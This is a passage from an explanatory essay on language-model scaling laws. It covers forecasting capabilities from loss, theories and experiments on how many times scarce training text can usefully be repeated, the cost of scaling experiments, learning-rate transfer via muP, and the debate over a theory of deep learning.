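| 1 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 100 | 56.4% | 86.7% |

A forecaster who stopped at 2 units could not tell the curves apart, a problem that the irreducible loss also causes in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues dealt with this problem by fitting a long stretch of each run. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the score at 100,000, and for a larger model they used the first 16,000 to predict the score at 45,000. The predictions were accurate, but they extrapolated compute by factors of only 2 and 2.8, compared with at least 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss.

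Khatri and colleagues also found that some training choices change the ceiling, while others mainly change how fast a model approaches it. A method that leads in a short run can therefore fall behind in a longer one, as can happen with text filters. Each curve applies to one pretrained model, one set of problems and one recipe, so developers cannot use it to forecast what will happen when they add new kinds of tasks. Anthropic already trains on thousands of reinforcement learning environments.

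Ivanov's study covers many developers at once and asks how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, adjusted for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula:

index = constant − slope × loss + 6.9 × years

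The formula explained 90% of the variation in the scores. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (35% to 75%). Ivanov concludes that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models.

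The 6.9-point figure may not carry over to a period when training data is short. All 19 models in the study were reasoning models, so the figure leaves out the large gain from introducing reasoning. From Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose by 10.5 points in eight months with no change in loss, or about 16 points a year. Developers short of data would also put more effort into post-training. The figure also includes everything that improved over time apart from loss, so it does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone.

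Even so, the figure should encourage developers who are short of text. If about half of recent progress does not depend on lower loss, a data shortage could stop the loss from falling without stopping capability from rising. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a program can check, and those can be easier to produce than good prose. Nobody knows how long gains without lower loss could continue on the same pretrained model, and the ceiling in Khatri's curve is a reason to expect diminishing returns.

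### Which abilities appear at which loss

When OpenAI published its graph, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that thezvi quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. This is nearly right as a broader point about forecasting, but unfair if taken literally, because OpenAI's test set is private and nobody outside the company could have made such a prediction.

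The closest thing to a counterexample is OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's loss and coding scores. Together, they imply a particular coding ability at a particular loss. But smaller models could already solve some of the coding problems, so OpenAI was predicting an improvement in an existing ability rather than the appearance of a new one.

Other results come less close to predicting a capability from loss in advance. Ruan and colleagues published their forecasts in advance but based them on scores from other benchmarks, not on loss. Du and colleagues found their loss threshold for exam questions only after training models past it. The link between 0.76 nats and groundbreaking mathematics was also observed after the fact.

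Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 nats predates the event, but "transformative capabilities" could describe almost any impressive result. A proper test would name the tasks, the kind of post-training and the amount of output allowed. The last two matter because loss alone does not determine ability. A list of abilities by loss based on GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 would have been wrong about o1 within months, even though the two models had exactly the same loss.

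## Measurement and theory compared when text is scarce

A developer who has run out of new text must decide how many times to reuse the old text and how large a model to train on it. Most theories of power laws assume that every example is new, so they do not help with these decisions. In 2025 two groups of theorists worked out how repetition affects linear regression, where a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Linear regression is much simpler than a language model, but theorists can derive its loss and find when repetition stops helping.

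### Repeated passes in linear regression

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, studied a model with N adjustable weights that learns from U noisy examples, one at a time, for D steps in total. As in the spectral theories, the data vary along many independent directions. The variation along direction i falls as i^(−p), and that direction's contribution to the correct answer falls as i^(−q). If p ≥ q > 1 and D is at most U^(p/q), then up to constant factors

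L − E ≈ 1/N^(q−1) + 1/D^((q−1)/p)

This formula does not include the number of unique examples, so a repeated example is worth about as much as a new one for the first U^(p/q − 1) epochs.

The limit arises because one error shrinks during training while another grows. After D steps, the model has learned roughly the first D^(1/p) directions, because directions along which the data vary less take longer to learn. The error from the remaining directions is about 1/D^((q−1)/p), and it shrinks with every step, whether or not the example is new. But the model also fits some of the noise in its examples, which adds an error of about 1/U for each direction learned, or D^(1/p)/U in total. The two errors are equal when D = U^(p/q).

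The table shows this calculation for a million examples, with p = 2, q = 1.5 and all unknown constants set to 1. The calculation assumes a model so large that its size does not matter.

| Epochs | Error from unlearned directions | Error from noise | Total | Total with fresh examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.018 | 0.003 | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
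| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

The limit here is 100 epochs. The theorem ignores constant factors, so data repeated up to that limit can count as "as good as new" and still give twice the excess loss of new data. At ten epochs, repetition raises the excess loss by only about 15%.

With these values of p and q, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.25 for a single pass and 0.33 for the best number of passes, and simulations came close to both. Halving the reducible loss would take 16 times as many unique examples in the first case and 8 times as many in the second. But repetition improves the exponent only if p is larger than q, which means the answer depends heavily on directions in which the data vary little. Otherwise, a single pass with a well-chosen learning rate achieves the best exponent.

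In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) calculated the effective data for several epochs of training on two main kinds of data, again in linear regression.

In one case, the data are noisy and vary substantially along a fixed number of directions. Effective data grow in proportion to the number of epochs at first, but level off at a constant times U × log U. The logarithm comes from the assumption that the learning rate stays constant during a run. A high rate makes the model fluctuate with the noise, and a low one makes it learn slowly. Even the best compromise loses a factor of about log U in a single pass, and extra epochs can recover only that loss. Yan and colleagues note that if the learning rate falls during training, the ceiling is at most a constant multiple of U. Language models normally train with a falling learning rate, so the U × log U result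 is weak evidence about them.

The other kind of data has no noise and resembles Hutter's. Each example contains one item, and an item's frequency falls with its rank i as i^(−f). But the model has to see the item of rank i about i^v times to learn it. The rarest item in a collection of U examples has a rank of about U^(1/f) and appears about once. The model therefore needs about U^(v/f) epochs to learn everything in the collection, and it cannot learn missing items from further passes. In a simulation with f = 3.5 and v = 1, the number of useful epochs grew as U^0.279, close to the predicted U^0.286. A thousand times as many examples would allow about seven times as many useful epochs.

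### Whether more text allows more repetition

These results conflict with Muennighoff's law, which uses one decay constant for collections of every size. Suppose a developer stops when the effective data have fallen to 75% of the tokens processed. With a decay constant of about 15, the developer would stop after roughly 11 epochs, whether the collection has a million tokens or a trillion.

Yan and colleagues tested this by training a model with 0.3 billion parameters for 100 epochs on five collections of web text, from 0.2 billion to 2 billion tokens. They found the 75% point by comparing these runs with one on 200 billion fresh tokens, and fitted

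epochs = 5.21 + 0.80 × log(U in billions)

With natural logarithms, this gives 3.9 epochs for the smallest collection and 5.8 for the largest. The increase is so slow that extrapolating to DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, far beyond the data, would give only 13 or 14 epochs. The experiment also used a single model size, so its results cannot separate the effect of more text from that of more text per parameter.

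Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, varied both. They trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs, and compared repeated runs with runs of the same model on fresh text. They defined a critical number of epochs, at which repeated tokens are on average worth half as much as fresh ones:

critical epochs ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

This is about 5.5 epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. Since D is the number of epochs times U, the formula can be rewritten in terms of unique text as

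critical epochs ≈ 3.7 × (U/N)^0.32

Giving the same model ten times as much text roughly doubles the critical number. If the model is also made ten times larger, the number stays the same. The theorists were therefore right that no single constant fits every collection, but the number seems to depend on the amount of text per parameter.

This is a problem for developers who enlarge their models without adding text. In a separate set of runs on a fixed collection of text, Chai and Xiong found that the best stopping point fell from about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

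Other measurements support the effect of model size more clearly than the effect of the amount of text. In the experiments of *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, larger models also reached their lowest loss after fewer epochs. But for a single model size, the number of epochs needed to reach the lowest loss stayed between about 9 and 14 as the text grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. This does not contradict the formula, because the point of lowest loss is not the point where repeated text loses half its value, but it leaves doubt about how much additional text helps.

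The critical number of epochs depends partly on the training recipe, which neither linear-regression theory takes into account. Chai and Xiong kept one recipe throughout, and their fitted law implies that with 0.5 billion unique tokens, more compute stops helping beyond a 164-million-parameter model trained for 5.3 epochs. Xu's team retuned weight decay for every model and still saw improvements at 1.4 billion parameters with only 0.1 billion unique tokens.

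### What experiments cost when text repeats

Experimenters have a great advantage because they can imitate scarcity by withholding text. For example, they can learn what 16 epochs do to a model by training a small one on a small sample of the web.

However, the small run has to repeat its text as often as the large one will. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) points out that a trial run and the final run can use the same mixture of texts and still differ greatly in how often they repeat them. Suppose a developer has 1 billion tokens of scarce text and wants it to make up 10% of the training mixture. A trial run of 10 billion tokens goes through the scarce text once, while a final run of 1 trillion tokens goes through it 100 times. To match that repetition, the trial would have to use only 10 million of the scarce tokens. If Chai and Xiong are right, the trial model should also be about a hundredth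 the size of the final one, so that the ratio of text to parameters stays the same.

Repetition also adds variables. When text is seen only once, testing every combination of five model sizes and five amounts of text takes 25 runs. When text is repeated, the number of epochs, the weight decay and the share of scarce text in the mixture also matter. Testing every combination of five values for all five variables takes 5^5 = 3,125 runs, and adding the learning rate raises that to 15,625. Changing one variable at a time would take only 21 runs for the five variables, but it would miss interactions such as the one between weight decay and epochs.

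A large laboratory could easily do all 3,125 runs. Training a 140-million-parameter model for 16 epochs on 100 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^18 operations, so the full set would take 4.2 × 10^21, less than half the compute used in Muennighoff's largest test of epochs against parameters. Extending the results to collections more than 100,000 times larger is the harder problem.

Fitted laws also differ most where developers have the fewest measurements. Muennighoff et al.'s law and Lovelace et al.'s law agree at one epoch, so testing which treats repetition correctly requires runs that repeat text. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single epoch on the same text. No effective-data law can represent this result. A law that adds a separate penalty for repetition, as Lovelace et al.'s does, fitted all their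 runs with a typical error of 3%, compared with 13% for an effective-data law.

A complete grid of these variables would still omit the order of the text, which also matters. When Chai and Xiong replayed one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, although the amount of text and the number of repeats were unchanged. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports that when only a tenth of the training tokens are repeats, the damage is worst at an intermediate number of repeats. In the worst case for the largest model, the repetition wasted about a third of the compute. Presumably, a model quickly memorises a tiny set of documents, while a large set repeated a few times is almost as good as new text. A linear-regression model gives a simple analogue of this pattern, so theory provides at least a reason not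 to assume that more repeats always do more harm.

### What a data exponent is worth without new data

Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, γ/(2β), is meant for models limited by data, but it predicts the benefit of more unique text, which a developer who has run out cannot get. It does not help the developer choose the number of epochs, the weight decay or the model size.

The data exponent can be used to estimate how much a shortage of text would slow a developer's progress. In Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, training sets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year. With the exponent of 0.141 predicted for WikiText, a year of such growth would lower the reducible loss by 12%, and a developer whose collection stopped growing would miss that reduction each year. With the exponent of 0.37 from Kim's experiments, the figure would be 28%. A developer could use the same calculation to decide how much to pay for a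 publisher's archive. The difference between 12% and 28% is large enough to change that decision, and a reliable theory of the exponent would be valuable for this reason alone.

Theories of repeated training address the developer's other choices, but so far they predict the direction of an effect and not its size. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* analyses models with random fixed features and concludes that the usual rules for dividing compute stop working at a budget of about U^(p+1), where p again describes how fast variation falls from one direction to the next. If p is 2, ten times as much text raises that limit 1,000-fold. As with the other spectral theories, it is unclear which p to use for a language model.

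The same theory explains why averaging several models helps. Under its assumptions, the part of the loss that grows late in training comes from differences between separately trained models, and averaging m models divides that part by m. In an experiment on 100 million tokens, the average of four models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than that of a single model twice as wide trained with the same compute. That is a large gain, but earlier experiments had shown that averaging helps before the theory explained why.

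### Theory for the shape, experiments for the constants

Forecasters can combine the two methods by using theory to decide what form a scaling law should take, then estimating its constants from experiments.

Bryant and Liu's formula for repeated text gives the correct loss in all six extreme cases they considered, whereas the Chinchilla form gives the wrong loss in five. They then fitted the formula's eight constants to results from language, image and physics models. In 16 of 18 tests on larger runs or larger datasets, it had a lower error than any competing formula, and the best competitor's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

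Theory may supply a wrong constraint. Bryant and Liu assume that an infinitely large model trained on a finite amount of text does no better than guessing. By contrast, Simon and colleagues describe a common belief among theorists, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis, that real networks are rough approximations of infinitely large ones, so making a network larger generally improves it. The tuned runs of Xu and colleagues fit this belief better, since the loss kept falling as the models grew. Bryant and Liu's formula may still forecast well within the range of ordinary training, where their assumption about infinitely large models has little effect.

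The SoftQ law of Xu and colleagues uses theory only to link its exponents, which makes the fit more stable if the link is correct.

Theory can also justify a more modest kind of forecast. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, mixed scarce text with general text and found that the best number of repeats changed with model size. They used several smaller models to narrow the choices for a larger model to a short list, without trying to predict the exact best number. They assumed that how two choices compare changes roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size. A simple scaling model, in which repetition has one effect that lowers the loss and another that raises it, supports this assumption. On medical papers and on court decisions, they fixed the list before training the larger models, and it contained the best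 of the tested numbers at both 200 million and 520 million parameters. A developer still has to train several large models, but far fewer than testing every choice would require.

Another way to combine measurement and theory is to take the data exponent from the statistics of text and fit only B and E. Two training runs would then be enough in principle. Suppose a model reaches a loss of 3.00 on 1 billion unique tokens and 2.80 on 10 billion. If the exponent is 0.2, E is 2.46 and the forecast for 1 trillion tokens is 2.59. If it is 0.3, E is 2.60 and the forecast is 2.65. An error of 0.1 in the exponent would change the forecast by about 0.06 nats, which is small next to the total loss but nearly a third of the 0.20 improvement measured between the two runs.

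### Settings that carry over between model sizes

Theory has had its clearest practical success in choosing the learning rate. Developers cannot afford to train a very large model dozens of times to find the best rate, and under the usual set-up the best rate for a small model is too high for a large one.

In a simplified case, a layer's output is the sum of contributions from w values, where w is the model's width. If a training step changes every weight by the same small amount in a helpful direction, the output moves by w times that amount. A step that is the right size at a width of 256 is therefore 16 times too large at 4,096. Real networks have several kinds of layer, which need different corrections.

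Yang and colleagues derived these corrections by asking what happens as the width goes to infinity. As Simon and colleagues explain, they wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width:

learning rate = η₀ × w^c

They then looked for values of c at which training neither stalls nor diverges. With these values, the model's internal features either stay at their random starting values or change as the model learns. Language models need to learn features, and this requirement determines the exponents. The resulting rules are called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. When researchers trained transformers of different widths on a collection of Wikipedia text, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual set-up but stayed almost constant under μP. A developer can therefore find η₀ with small models and use it for a large one.

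μP also makes scaling experiments more informative, because a forecaster can compare models of different widths more fairly without repeating the learning-rate search at each size. Without μP, using one learning rate for all sizes leaves some models better tuned than others, and the fitted curve partly reflects the tuning.

The theory describes infinitely wide models, but real models have widths far smaller than the size of their datasets, and theorists only partly understand why the best settings stabilise so quickly as width grows. They have extended the theory to depth, but other dimensions remain unresolved. When text is scarce, the most important missing rules are for weight decay and the number of epochs. The best values of both varied widely in Xu's experiments, so a developer could not copy them from the smallest model to the largest. A rule for these settings as reliable as μP would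 cut the 3,125-run grid to 125 runs by removing two of its five variables.

### The dispute over a theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues make the broadest case for theory. They expect a "mechanics" of learning to emerge that predicts overall quantities such as the loss, much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. They are optimistic mainly because researchers know the equations of training exactly and can measure every parameter at every step, which is rarely possible in other sciences. They answer the objection that decades of work have produced no such theory by arguing that the successful models worth explaining are recent and that many more researchers now study them. They do not expect to explain a whole language model soon, but they think partial theories are already useful, and μP is one of their main examples.

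Critics accept that a theory of this kind may exist but doubt that it will be useful. They object that it has mostly explained facts experiments had already established. μP is the main exception, and they argue that engineers could have found its rules by trial and error or from a toy model. Some also think that if sophisticated theories of the learning process explain little about the best models, the missing explanation may lie in the structure of the data. Simon and colleagues answer that a theory of data is part of the same project. The essay *thoughts on learning mechanics*, which is sympathetic to them, concedes that no satisfying theory of data exists yet.

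That gap is serious for forecasts about text, because filtering and rewriting change the data and can change the exponent. Experimenters can measure again when this happens, and they have passed tests that theorists have not, such as predicting GPT-4's loss before it was trained. But their conclusions about repeating data have been much less stable. Refitting a few constants reversed the advice drawn from Muennighoff's law, and stronger weight decay removed the advantage of diffusion models. An experimenter who knows only that one recipe worked cannot tell which changes will overturn the result.

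Simon and colleagues call predicting scaling exponents in advance a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws, and both those who fit scaling laws and those who develop theories of learning can accept that test. The essay argues that the exact number matters less than what a correct prediction would show, because an exponent reflects the data, the architecture and the training method together. But the number itself matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to buy more text.
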